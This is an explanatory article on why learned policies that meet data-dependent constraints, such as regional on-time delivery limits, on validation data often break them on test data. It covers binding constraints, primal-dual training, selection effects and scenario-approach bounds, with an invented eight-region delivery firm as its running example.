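# Learned policies that meet a constraint on validation data and break it on test data

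## What a constrained policy is and how it is tested

In machine learning and operations research, a policy is a rule that maps a situation to a decision, such as which van takes a parcel, how much stock a shop orders, or whether a patient receives a drug. A learned policy is one that an algorithm has fitted to data, and a classifier counts as a policy once somebody acts on its output. Training usually has one objective, a quantity to minimize or maximize, such as cost or profit. Often there is also a constraint, which requires something else only to stay within a limit. A hospital may want the best average outcome from a treatment while the rate of some side effect stays below a ceiling, which is the problem in *Policy learning under constraint* (2026). The operator of a computer network may want the cheapest routing that delivers enough data on time, as in *A Constrained RL Approach for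 Cost-Efficient Delivery of Latency-Sensitive Applications* (2026).

A policy can meet its constraint on the data its developers worked with and break it on other data. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) asked whether a classifier that meets such a constraint in training will still meet it at evaluation time. They answered "not quite", because developers should expect slight violations even when the new cases come from exactly the same source as the training data. The research literature calls this subject constraint generalisation. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) uses "fairness overfitting" for the same problem where the constraint limits how differently a model treats groups of people, and reports it in neural networks. "Constraint migration", another name for the failure,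 is not an established term.

### A delivery firm with eight regions

Suppose a delivery firm serves eight regions. Its dispatching policy assigns each new order to a van and a departure based on the order's address, size and promised time. The firm wants the cheapest policy whose service level, the share of orders that arrive on time, is at least 95% in every region, so it has one objective and eight constraints. It tries out candidate policies on 400 validation orders per region, 3,200 in all.

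The firm is invented, but its limit is ordinary. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, cut Royal Mail's target for second-class letters delivered within three working days from 98.5% to 95% in *Reforming the postal service so it delivers what people need* (2025). Ofcom reasoned that the old targets would carry higher costs, which customers would have to cover through higher prices. Because punctuality costs money, an algorithm that minimises cost will tend to provide no more of it than the limit requires. Missing the limit can cost money too. According to *The Data-driven Newsvendor Problem* (van der Laan, Teunter and colleagues, 2019), contracts typically enforce the service levels that companies promise.

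The invented firm has eight limits instead of one overall limit because a firm that looks only at the total can reach it by serving the easy addresses well and neglecting the rest. *Same-Day Delivery with Fairness* (2020) describes how dispatching policies that maximise the overall service level, here the share of requests that the dispatcher accepts, tend to favour customers who take fewer resources to serve. Its remedy is to divide the service area into regions and give weight to the region with the lowest service level. The invented firm goes further and sets a minimum service level for each region.

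### The problem in symbols

Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, write the problem, for a single constraint, as

$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}[f(\theta; Z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[g(\theta; Z)] \le 0.$$

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy and Z for one random case, such as one order. The function f gives the cost of that case under the policy, and g gives its contribution to the constraint. E denotes the average over the whole population of cases, including those nobody has recorded.

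For one region of the delivery firm, let g be −0.05 for an order that arrives on time and 0.95 for one that arrives late, so that one late order offsets nineteen on-time ones. The average of g, called the constraint value, is then 0.95 minus the service level. It is −0.01 at a service level of 96%, which leaves one percentage point of slack, and 0.02 at 93%, which is a violation by two points. With eight regions there are eight constraint values, each averaged over one region's orders, and all of them have to be zero or less.

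Nobody can compute E, because the firm has only a finite number of orders. What it can solve is the same problem with averages over a sample of n cases:

$$\text{minimise } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\theta; Z_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(\theta; Z_i) \le 0.$$

Every policy has a true constraint value, which is the average over the population, and a measured constraint value, which is an estimate of that average from one sample. A solution of the sample problem meets the measured constraint by construction, but Xue and colleagues point out that it may not meet the true one. If 380 of a region's 400 orders arrive on time, the measured value is exactly zero, but the true value may be above or below zero.

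The learned policy also depends on the sample. *Policy learning under constraint* repeated its simulation 50 times at each sample size, and each repetition produced a different policy. The policies' true constraint values varied widely when the samples were small and less as the samples grew.

### Constraints that hold on every decision

Some limits cannot fail in this way. For example, a van has a fixed capacity, and the software can check it before each pickup. Learned routing methods mostly enforce such limits by masking, as *LMask* (2025) notes. At each step, the model scores every possible next stop, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. *Learning to Optimize* (2026) adds minus infinity to the score of any pickup that would overload the vehicle, which makes its probability exactly zero. The van then stays within its capacity on any data, provided the recorded parcel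 sizes are right.

*Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) reports that a model trained under strict masking on a hard routing problem converged sooner than one trained without it, but on noticeably worse routes. The paper's proposed method still applies a mask in a final step so that every route it returns is valid.

The firm cannot mask lateness, because it does not yet know about the traffic jam when it dispatches a van. Nor does the limit forbid any particular late order, since it permits one in twenty. Whether the firm meets a 95% service level depends on both the policy and the population of orders. Xue and colleagues call such constraints data-dependent. Their other examples include limits on the share of cases where a new model disagrees with its predecessor, and on the share of customers a company's model picks for a special offer. They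 contrast these with constraints on a model's structure, such as a cap on the number of non-zero parameters, which anyone can verify by counting and which therefore do not raise the question of generalisation.

### Training, validation, fresh and test data

The four kinds of data differ in where they come from and in what the developers have already done with them.

| Data | In the delivery example | Use |
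|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past orders | The algorithm fits the policy to them |
| Validation data | 400 further orders per region | The firm tunes, compares and chooses policies on them |
| Fresh sample | Other orders from the same source and period as the validation data | The firm measures the chosen policy on them; no development decision has used them |
| Test data | Orders that the firm holds back to the end, often from later weeks or other conditions | The firm measures the final policy on them |

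A fresh sample is useful because it is independent of the policy. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) formally states the condition that a controller's designers must not assess it on cases they used to design or adapt it. Validation orders meet this condition until the firm prefers one policy to another because of its results on those orders. For the same reason, *A Constrained RL Approach for Cost-Efficient Delivery of Latency-Sensitive Applications* fixes the policy before the 2,000 test episodes, which follow 20,000 training episodes and 10,000 more to improve the policy.

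Authors use "validation" in slightly different ways. Cotter and colleagues split their training data in two, fit the model on one half and use the other to decide how heavily to penalise each constraint. They call the second half the validation set, which is a fitting name because they use it to make a development decision.

One of their experiments closely resembles the delivery example. A classifier at Google predicted whether two business descriptions referred to the same business. Its recall, the share of true matches it found, had to be at least 95% in each of the 16 most common countries, and three other limits also applied. With one of their training algorithms, the worst constraint value across all the limits averaged 0.003 on the validation data and 0.041 on the test data, over 100 random splits. The constraint gap is the measured constraint value on test data minus the value on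 validation data, here nearly four percentage points. If the worst limit was one of the recall limits, recall in that country was about 91% on the test data instead of the required 95%.

Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because the worst of nineteen noisy measurements will usually be above zero even for a policy that sits exactly at every limit. The averages are not enough to determine how much. Small samples were a known problem with this dataset. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) reported its worst constraint generalisation on it and pointed to the very small datasets behind some of the regional constraints.

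### How precisely 400 orders measure a service level

Even a perfectly independent sample gives only an estimate. The usual gauge of its precision is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured share and the true one. For yes-or-no outcomes such as on time or late, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where p is the measured share and n the number of cases. Miller wrote it down for tests of language models, but the reasoning is general: treat the cases at hand as random draws from a much larger population and ask how much the result would vary from draw to draw.

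With p = 0.95 and n = 400, the standard error is about 1.09 percentage points. If a region's true service level is exactly 95%, roughly two samples in three will show something between 93.9% and 96.1%, and about one in twenty will fall outside 92.9% to 97.1%. A policy whose true service level in a region is only 94% will still pass, with at least 380 of 400 orders on time, in nearly one sample out of four. The firm would need four times as many orders to halve the standard error.

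The firm's 3,200 validation orders are enough to estimate the overall service level to within about 0.4 points, but the limit applies to each region. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make the same point about large benchmarks that consist of small sub-tasks, where analysts have to treat each sub-task separately, with its own small n. In their simulations with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If every order in a sample arrives on time, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. They warn against using the formula on samples of fewer than a few hundred cases, so 400 orders should be just about enough.

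A more serious problem for a delivery firm is that orders are not independent. If a van breaks down, all forty parcels on it are late, so forty parcels on one van provide much less information than forty parcels on forty vans. Miller found the same problem in a reading test with many questions per passage, where the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave once the calculation allowed for the grouping. The effect may be smaller in delivery data, but if it were as large, the standard error of 1.1 points would become 3.3, and 400 orders would hardly be enough to distinguish a service level of 95% from one of 90%.

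### Four causes of a test violation

Suppose that a policy passes validation in all eight regions and that one region then shows a service level of 93% on the test data. There are four possible causes:

- Noise in the test sample: the true service level is at least 95%, and the test orders happened to include an unusual number of late ones.
- Selection effect: the firm chose the policy for looking good on the validation orders, and part of that good look was luck that does not carry over to other orders.
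- Distribution shift: the validation and test orders come from different populations, for instance from May and from December.
- Inconsistent measurement: the two evaluations did not compute the service level in the same way, for instance because one counted cancelled orders as late and the other left them out.

Whether a policy meets a constraint can depend on how the constraint is measured. Ofcom's *Investigation into Royal Mail’s quality of service performance in 2025/26* (2026) explains that Royal Mail's targets apply to an annual average that excludes the Christmas period. A developer who checked a policy against that average and then tested it on December's post would change both the population and the measuring rule.

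If noise alone causes the violation on test data, nothing is wrong with the policy. A real failure occurs when a policy passes validation but its true constraint value under test conditions is above zero. This can happen even when conditions stay the same. van der Laan and colleagues simulated a shop where the relationship between price and demand never changed. Using data from up to 200 past periods, an existing method considered the stocking rules that would have met demand in at least 90% of those periods and picked the one with the least surplus. The chosen rule's true service level reached 90% in at most a fifth of the simulations. The method failed because it fitted the rule too closely to the same periods it used to check the limit, not because of distribution shift or a difference in how the constraint was defined.

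A policy can break its constraint on test data for several reasons at once, and a single bad test result is consistent with all of them. Telling them apart takes more measurements. The most important is on a fresh sample drawn under the same conditions as the validation data, because the policy can't have been selected for doing well on that sample by luck.

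## Why optimisation leaves a policy at the limit of a constraint

A policy can miss its limit even when conditions have not changed, because training has left it no margin for error. Suppose an early version of the delivery firm's policy delivers 97% of one region's orders on time, two percentage points above the required 95%. That slack costs the firm money in half-empty vans and early departures. An algorithm that minimises cost will therefore cut vans until the service level drops to 95%, and only the constraint stops it from cutting more. Such a constraint is called binding, which means that the best policy meets it with no slack and that relaxing it would lower the cost.

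### The multiplier as the price of a constraint

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which adds every constraint to the objective with a weight of its own:

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = F(\theta) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, G_k(\theta), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

Here F is the average cost of the policy θ, G<sub>k</sub> is the constraint value in region k, and the weight λ<sub>k</sub> is the constraint's multiplier. In the delivery example, the constraint value is the share of late orders minus 0.05, so a multiplier of £8 adds £8 to the cost for each late order and takes 40 pence off every order. The 40 pence is the same for all policies, so minimising the Lagrangian is equivalent to minimising cost with an £8 fine for each late order in that region.

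To see where the £8 might come from, suppose that the cheapest way to keep a region's late share at ℓ costs 4 + 0.02/ℓ pounds per order. That is £4.20 with 10% of orders late, £4.40 with 5% and £6 with 1%, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Under a fine of λ pounds, the firm minimises

$$4 + \frac{0.02}{\ell} + \lambda(\ell - 0.05),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives ℓ = √(0.02/λ). The fine that leads to a late share of exactly 5% is £8. It is also what the limit costs the firm at the margin. If the limit tightened from 5% late to 4.9%, the cost would rise by about 0.8 pence per order, which is roughly £8 for each late order avoided.

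At the best policy, every constraint satisfies λ<sub>k</sub>G<sub>k</sub> = 0, a condition called complementary slackness, so either a region has no slack or its fine is zero. If a region had both slack and a positive fine, the firm would be spending money to prevent lateness that the limit allows, and a lower fine would give a cheaper policy still within the limit. In a compact city centre, the cheapest schedule may get 98% of orders there on time even without a fine. The region then has slack, its fine is zero and the limit has no effect on the policy.

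### A primal-dual training loop

The firm does not know the right fines in advance. Primal-dual training finds them by switching between the policy (the primal variable) and the multipliers (the dual variables). *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* treats this as a game in which one player chooses θ to make the Lagrangian small and the other chooses λ to make it large. Its basic algorithm repeats three steps:

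1. Fit the policy that minimises the Lagrangian at the current fines.
2. Measure each constraint value on the sample.
3. Add the constraint value, times a step size, to the fine, and set the fine to zero if the result is negative.

The table shows this loop for the region with the cost formula above, starting from a fine of £2 with a step size of 200.

| Round | Fine per late order | Service level of the fitted policy | Constraint value, in percentage points | Next fine |
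|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.00 | 90.00% | +5.00 | £12.00 |
| 2 | £12.00 | 95.92% | −0.92 | £10.16 |
| 3 | £10.16 | 95.56% | −0.56 | £9.04 |
| 4 | £9.04 | 95.30% | −0.30 | £8.45 |
| 5 | £8.45 | 95.13% | −0.13 | £8.18 |
| 6 | £8.18 | 95.05% | −0.05 | £8.07 |

The policy from the second round meets the limit with almost a point to spare. This makes the constraint value negative, which lowers the fine, so the next policy is a little less punctual. The loop settles only when the policy reaches the limit, except in a region where lateness has no net benefit even without a fine. In that case, the fine falls to zero and stays there.

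*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* points out that when the model is a neural network, the loop may never settle and may swing between different solutions. The paper proposes a policy that picks at random among the policies from different rounds, with probabilities that a linear programme calculates. With m constraints, a mixture of at most m + 1 policies is enough, which would be nine for the delivery firm. The linear programme selects the mixture with the best objective value that keeps to the limits, within a small tolerance, so it too removes slack.

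The count of late orders also jumps from one whole number to the next as the parameters change, so the algorithm has no slope to follow. The paper's method fits the policy to a smooth substitute for the count but adjusts the fines according to the real count, so training still aims at the actual limit.

A developer could avoid the loop by setting the penalties by hand. The paper advises against this because several hand-set penalties can interact in unexpected ways, while a limit such as 80% recall in India means the same thing however many other limits there are. The drawback of using limits is that the policy ends up exactly at the number the developer set, as measured on the sample.

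### Why about half of such policies miss the true limit

The loop responds to the measured constraint value, not to the true one. Xue and colleagues showed that if the constraint is binding, the policy that solves the sample problem therefore meets the true constraint with a probability that approaches one half as the sample grows.

The idea of the proof is short. Write Ĝ for the measured constraint value and G for the true one, θ̂ for the policy fitted to the sample and θ* for the best policy in the population. Because the constraint is binding, Ĝ(θ̂) = 0 and G(θ*) = 0. With a large sample, θ̂ is close to θ*, so the sampling error is nearly the same for both policies. Hence

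$$G(\hat\theta) = G(\hat\theta) - \hat G(\hat\theta) \approx G(\theta^*) - \hat G(\theta^*) = -\hat G(\theta^*).$$

In words, the true constraint value of the fitted policy is about equal to the sampling error at the best policy, with the sign reversed. If the sample happened to contain unusually few late orders, the measured service level was too flattering, the optimiser cut too many vans, and the true service level is below 95%. If the sample contained unusually many late orders, the firm has bought more punctuality than it needed. By the central limit theorem, the error follows a normal distribution around zero:

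$$\sqrt{n}\; G(\hat\theta) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}\big(0, \operatorname{Var}[g(\theta^*; Z)]\big).$$

A normal distribution centred on zero has half its mass on each side. In the full proof, Xue and colleagues also account for noise in the measured cost, which shifts the fitted policy too. To leading order, this noise shifts the policy only in directions that leave the constraint value unchanged, so it does not affect the result.

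The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The cases are independent draws from one population, and the fitted policy approaches the best one as the sample grows.
- The cost and the constraint change smoothly with the policy's parameters, and extreme values are rare.
- There is only one best policy, with only one set of multipliers, and it does not lie on the edge of the permitted range of parameters.
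- The multiplier is strictly positive. This excludes constraints that make no difference to the best policy, including one that the cheapest policy happens to meet exactly.
- Around the best policy, the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction.

Many learned policies break some of these conditions. The number of late orders does not change smoothly with a policy's parameters, and a neural network usually has many parameter settings that do equally well. For such policies, one half is only a rough guide.

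More data reduces the size of the violation but not its frequency. If the firm enforces the limit on 400 orders from a region, the true service level varies around 95% with a standard deviation of 1.09 points. Half of the policies fall short, by 0.87 points on average. With 40,000 orders, half still fall short, but the average shortfall is only 0.09 points, which few customers would notice. Whether such a small shortfall matters depends on the contract. A regulator who checks only whether the figure is at least 95% treats 94.9% as a failure, however much data the firm used.

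A separate validation check catches some of these policies. Suppose the firm enforces the limit on 400 training orders and then checks each policy on 400 other orders from the same region. About half of the policies will pass, and under the normal approximation about a quarter of those that pass still have a true service level below 95%.

### Eight limits at once

When several constraints bind, Xue and colleagues find that the errors jointly follow a normal distribution, and the policy meets all its limits only if every error is in the favourable direction. If the K errors are independent, the probability of this is 2<sup>−K</sup>, or about 0.4% for eight regions. A firm that trains a policy to sit at the limit in all eight regions should expect at least one region to be truly below it, and four on average.

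Independence is a reasonable starting point for the delivery firm, because each order belongs to only one region. But storms and strikes delay vans in several regions at once, so the errors rise and fall together. If the errors in every pair of regions had a correlation of one half, the chance of meeting all eight limits would be one in nine. Whatever the correlation, the chance cannot exceed one half if at least one constraint is binding. Regions with real slack do not count towards K, so if only three of the eight limits are binding, the chance is one in eight, assuming independence.

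Xue and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated shop that stocks four products. The shop maximised profit while limiting how far its stock could fall short of demand in each of two product groups. They ran the simulation 1,000 times at each sample size (30, 300 and 3,000). As the samples grew, the share of runs that met the limits approached the predicted share. However, every version included a correction for sampling error, and the mildest correction aimed for a 60% chance of meeting each limit. The simulation supports the formula that yields the figure of one half, but it did not measure how often the uncorrected method fails.

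The uncorrected failure rate comes from their experiment with Adult, a public dataset on incomes. The classifier predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraint capped the difference between the share of men and the share of women predicted to earn more than that, with caps from one to five percentage points. The whole dataset served as the population, so the true constraint value could be calculated, and each training sample was drawn from it at random. Over 100 repetitions, the uncorrected method broke the true limit about half of the time. The standard error of that rate is five points, so the result could not distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 55%. It does show that the prediction holds roughly for a constraint made of counts, which the theorem does not strictly cover.

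They also tried the split-data approach of Cotter and colleagues, which met the limit on Adult only slightly more often than the uncorrected method. We would expect this from the proof for a model with few parameters. Multipliers set on separate data still push the measured constraint value to zero on that data, and the sampling error there is as likely as not to make the model look more compliant than it is.

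### Why flexible models do worse than one half

The proof requires the fitted policy to be so close to the best one that both have nearly the same sampling error. This condition can fail when a model has many parameters and little data. The optimiser picks the cheapest policy that reaches 95% punctuality on the sample. Where punctuality costs money, the measured punctuality of the cheapest policies is often partly due to luck.

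Suppose a region has 40 districts with ten recorded orders each, all carried by slow van. In every district, the slow van is late for 10% of orders in the long run. A fast van is never late but costs more. To meet the 95% limit on new orders, the firm needs fast vans in 20 districts. In the sample, some districts had three or four late orders out of ten and about 14 had none, by chance. An optimiser that can choose for each district separately will give fast vans to the districts with the most recorded late orders. It needs only about eight fast vans to reduce the late orders in the sample from 40 to 20. The measured service level is then 95%, but the slow vans in the other 32 districts will still be late for 10% of new orders, so the true level is about 92%.

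This shortfall occurs in almost every sample, not in half of them. It comes from the freedom to choose district by district. If the firm could only decide how many districts get fast vans, in an order fixed beforehand, it would choose about 20 and end up near 95%, above or below it about equally often. With a hundred recorded orders per district, chance variation partly averages out, and the true level rises to about 94%. The one-half result applies once the sample is very large compared with the number of things the policy can adjust.

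There is little direct evidence on how much flexibility matters. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* observes that how well a constraint generalises depends on the underlying data, the type of model and how hard the constraint is to satisfy, and it recommends larger datasets for constraints. In a more striking case, the stocking rules that van der Laan and colleagues simulated missed their limit in at least four fifths of the simulations.

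### Rules that must hold in every sampled case

For one class of problems, mathematics gives an exact account of how a policy's flexibility affects its failure rate on new data. The scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory, deals with rules that a decision must satisfy in every sampled case, not just on average. Suppose the delivery firm wants at least 95% of orders on time every day. It collects N past days and looks for the cheapest policy that would have met the limit on all of them. The policy's measured failure rate is zero by construction. Its true failure rate, which the literature calls the violation probability, is the probability that it misses the limit on a new day.

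Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proved that the expected violation probability is at most

$$\frac{d}{N+1},$$

where d is the number of decision variables, the numbers that the optimiser can adjust. With 10 variables and 499 days this gives 2%. The result holds whatever the distribution of the cases, as long as they are independent draws from it and the problem is convex. Convexity means, roughly, that a blend of two policies that meet the rule also meets it and costs no more than the same blend of their costs.

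The formula comes from an argument about leaving out one day. If one of 500 days is set aside at random and the policy is fitted to the other 499, the policy can fail on the omitted day only if including it would have changed the solution. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, call a case whose removal changes the solution a support constraint, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. With 10 variables, at most 10 of the 500 days are support constraints, so the chance that the omitted day is one of them is at most 10 in 500.

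Each additional variable therefore lets the optimiser fit one more sampled day exactly. With 100 variables and the same 499 past days, the bound is 20%, even though the policy still has no failures on those days.

An average of 2% does not exclude an unlucky sample with a much higher violation probability. Campi and Garatti therefore bounded the chance that the violation probability V exceeds a chosen level ε:

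$$P(V > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^{i} (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

This bound cannot be improved in general, because it is exact for problems that always have d support constraints. For 10 variables, 581 cases are enough to keep the violation probability below 5% in all but one in 100,000 samples. An earlier bound required 1,344 cases.

The 2008 bound assumes that every possible sample allows at least one solution. Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, considered this quite restrictive and extended the theory to problems where some samples allow none. Newer results replace the number of variables with a quantity the developer can observe after solving the problem. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, describe software that counts the cases in the smallest set of samples needed to reconstruct the solution, and bases the bound on that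 count. A policy with many parameters therefore gets a good guarantee if only a few cases determine it.

Counting the cases that determine the solution is harder for neural networks because they are not convex. In a convex problem, these are usually the cases where the policy is exactly at the limit. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) explains that in non-convex problems, a case with slack can also help determine the solution. A developer therefore cannot find the relevant days just by looking for those with no slack.

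The scenario bound does not apply directly to the firm's original limit, which is an average over orders and allows one in twenty to be late. In both settings, however, the optimiser uses up any slack in the sample, and the policy does somewhat worse on new cases.

### A queue with fifty limits

An optimised policy can end up close to its limits, as did a pricing policy that Dieker, Hackman and colleagues (2026) studied in *QPLEX Decision Processes*. The service has 20 servers and five waiting places, and runs for 50 periods. In each period, the policy sets a price for new customers based on how many are already in the system. A higher price keeps some customers away. The aim is to maximise revenue while keeping the probability that anybody is waiting at or below 5% in every period, which makes 50 constraints.

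They then simulated the finished policy ten million times. The highest probability of a queue in any period was 0.0523, against the limit of 0.05, and the probability was almost exactly at the limit in quite a few other periods. Prices were highest just before those periods, so the policy was turning customers away in time to avoid breaking the limit and otherwise admitting as many as it could.

The excess of 0.0023 must come from the deterministic approximation of the queue used in training or from the penalty for exceeding the limit, which discourages violations without ruling them out. Sampling noise in training data cannot explain it, because training used no sampled data, and with ten million runs the simulation's own error is far too small. Dieker and colleagues regard the policy as meeting its limits for all practical purposes, which seems fair for an excess of about a quarter of a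 percentage point. But a policy with half a percentage point of slack would have stayed within the limit despite the same error.

A larger modelling error had much worse effects. Another policy was trained on the common simplifying assumption that the time a customer still needs does not depend on how long the service has already lasted. The policy appeared to meet its limits under that assumption, but it severely violated many of them when simulated with the correct service times.

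They also searched a much cruder class of policies, with only four price settings, fixed across all periods. Most of the 1,296 candidates either broke the 5% limit by a wide margin or met it with plenty of slack. The best one that met the limit had slack because its settings were too coarse to bring it close to the limit, and it earned 23% less than the detailed policy. Part of that difference comes from adjusting prices over time, but the difference still shows how strong the incentive to use flexible policies can be.

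### When the mechanism is absent

Optimisation pushes a policy to a limit only if meeting that limit raises costs. In the city centre where the cheapest schedule already delivers 98% of orders on time, the multiplier is zero, and the probability of meeting the true limit approaches one as the sample grows. The same holds where punctuality saves money, for instance because late parcels lead to second delivery attempts.

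The firm does not know beforehand which of its eight limits are binding. Xue and colleagues suggest solving the sample problem once and noting which limits have no slack. They prove that the probability of identifying the binding limits this way approaches one as the sample grows. In small samples, schedules can break a limit that is not binding. If a region's cheapest schedule has a true service level of 95.3%, its 95% limit is not binding, but schedules fitted to different samples of 400 orders may easily differ by more than 0.3 percentage points, and some of them will be below 95%.

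The firm can also leave slack during training by requiring 96% or 97% on the sample when the real limit is 95%. The optimiser then removes any slack beyond the stricter figure, so the policy breaks the real limit only if sampling error has overstated its result by more than one or two percentage points. Xue and colleagues calculate how much slack is needed to meet the real limit with a chosen probability.

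## How choosing policies on validation data makes a constraint look satisfied

When the delivery firm chooses a policy because it did well on the 400 validation orders per region, part of that policy's result is luck. This selection effect occurs even when conditions stay the same, and it tends to grow with the number of policies the firm tries.

### Decisions that turn validation data into training data

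Developers seldom fit a policy's main parameters to validation data, but smaller decisions made on that data can have the same effect on a constraint. A primal-dual loop that measures lateness on the validation orders fits its fines to those orders. A firm can also fit a threshold to them. Suppose its dispatcher sends a van early whenever the predicted risk of lateness exceeds a cut-off, and the firm raises the cut-off until the validation service level falls to exactly 95%. The measured constraint value is then zero by construction, and about half of such policies miss the true limit, as they do when training enforces the limit directly.

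Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the size of a neural network. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 10% of cases, the setting with the best validation error did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. The study measured prediction error, and the harm was usually mild. But a policy that only just meets a constraint on validation data will break it if the constrained quantity is even slightly worse on new data.

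Training produces a series of versions, so deciding which one to use is also a choice. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents trained other models and decided which version to submit. Claude Opus 5.5 checked versions on 56 held-out tasks in six rounds and submitted step 98 instead of the final step, 111. GPT-6.1 Sol chose update 60 of 81 with the help of 26 reserved tasks. Claude Opus 5 submitted its last step, and its score differed from the others by no more than noise, so the selection made no obvious difference. With 26 tasks, of which a model solves about half, the standard error is nearly ten percentage points, which is too large to rank neighbouring versions.

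### Twenty candidates that should all fail

Suppose the firm has 20 candidate policies and that in one region every one of them truly delivers 94% of orders on time, against the limit of 95%. A candidate passes validation if at most 20 of the 400 orders are late. Each order is late with probability 6%, so the binomial distribution gives the chance of a pass:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{20} \binom{400}{k}\, 0.06^{k}\, 0.94^{400-k} \approx 0.235.$$

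If the candidates' results are independent, all 20 fail with probability 0.765<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.5%. So at least one passes with probability 99.5%, and an average of 4.7 pass. The table shows how these figures change with the number of candidates when all of them are truly at 94%.

| Independent candidates | Chance that at least one passes | Average number that pass | Median of the best measured service level |
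|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 0.2 | 94.0% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 1.2 | 95.25% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 4.7 | 96.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 235 | 97.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 2,349 | 98.0% |

Candidates that pass have an average measured service level of 95.5%, so the selection effect is about 1.5 percentage points. If the firm picks the candidate with the highest measured level of the 20, that level averages 96.1% and the effect is 2.1 points. On a fresh sample, the chosen policy would average 94% and would fail the constraint about three times in four.

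### Correlated candidates and several regions

These figures assume that the candidates' results are independent, as if the firm had measured each candidate on a separate set of 400 orders. In practice it measures all of them on the same orders, and a parcel for a remote farm is likely to be late under every policy. The results are therefore correlated, which makes it less likely that at least one candidate passes by luck. In a normal approximation where every pair of candidates has a correlation of 0.5, the chance drops from 99.5% to 77%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 45%, and 20 identical policies have the same 23.5% chance as one.

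The average number of passes is still 4.7 whatever the correlation, but correlated policies tend to pass together. A firm that sees 15 of 20 similar policies pass may take this as confirmation that they meet the constraint, when all 15 have benefited from the same easy sample.

Requiring a candidate to pass in several regions usually makes a lucky pass rarer. The chance doesn't change if the other seven regions have plenty of slack, but optimisation tends to remove slack. If those seven are truly at exactly 95%, each passes with a probability of about 56%, and a candidate passes in all eight regions only about 0.4% of the time, assuming the regions are independent. The chance of at least one full pass is then 8% among 20 independent candidates and 98% among 1,000. If all eight regions are truly at 94%, a candidate passes everywhere about once in 108,000 attempts.

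This protection disappears if the firm can tune each region separately, because it then needs only one lucky setting per region rather than a single policy that is lucky in all eight. Suppose it tries 20 independent settings in each region. Even if every setting is truly at 94%, the firm has a 96% chance of finding a passing setting for each of the eight regions.

### Why the cheapest passing candidate is often a lucky one

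So far all the candidates were equally bad, but real candidates differ, and the firm wants the cheapest one that passes. Under the cost formula used earlier for one region, a policy with 6% of orders late costs £4.33 per order and one with 4% late costs £4.50. Suppose 15 of the 20 candidates have a true on-time rate of 96% and the other five have a true rate of 94%.

A good candidate passes with a probability of about 87%, so about 13 good ones and one bad one pass in a typical round. If the firm chose at random among the candidates that passed, it would pick a bad one about 8% of the time. But it chooses the cheapest, and the bad ones are all cheaper than the good ones. It therefore picks a bad one whenever at least one of the five bad ones passes. If the results are independent, this happens 74% of the time, even though three quarters of the candidates meet the limit.

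The trade-off between cost and punctuality causes this bias. A policy that saves money by being late more often, and therefore needs luck to pass on the validation data, will look cheaper than one that passes reliably. The cheapest policies that pass are therefore the most likely to have been lucky. If punctuality adds no cost, a policy's cost is unrelated to its luck, and the bias disappears.

### One dataset for the parameters and another for the multipliers

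The multipliers have to be fitted to some data, and the two-dataset method of Cotter and colleagues is meant to limit the harm this does. It treats the multipliers like hyperparameters and chooses them on data that was not used to fit the policy's parameters. Two players take turns, each with its own half of the data. The two players share a set of weights that add up to one, with one weight for the cost and one for each constraint.

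1. Split the data at random into a training half and a validation half, and give the cost and all the constraints equal weights.
2. The first player fits the policy's parameters on the training half. It minimises the weighted sum of the cost and the constraints, using smooth substitutes for the constraints where necessary.
3. The second player measures the real constraint values of that policy on the validation half and shifts weight towards the constraints it breaks.
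4. Repeat the last two steps many times and store the policy from each round.
5. Return a policy that picks at random among the stored ones, with a higher probability for rounds in which the cost had a large weight. Weight moves to the cost when the constraints hold, so these tend to be the rounds that met the limits.

For one version of this method, Cotter and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true constraint values of all the stored policies differ from the validation values by less than

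$$B\,\sqrt{\frac{m \ln(10\tilde{B}/\epsilon) + \ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here m is the number of constraints and n is the number of validation cases. B is the width of the range of values one case can contribute to a constraint, B̃ is an upper bound on the size of any cost or constraint term, and ε is a tolerance for how far the game can be from equilibrium. The expression does not include the size of the model.

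The reason is that the possible policies can be counted in advance. This version rounds the weights to a finite grid before the first player uses them, and each grid point leads to one policy, using only the training half. The full list of possible policies is therefore fixed before anybody looks at the validation half. This is the same situation as with the 20 candidates, except that the list is much longer, and the possible error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. The list is no longer for a model with a million parameters than for a small one, but an extra constraint adds a dimension to the grid and multiplies the number of points.

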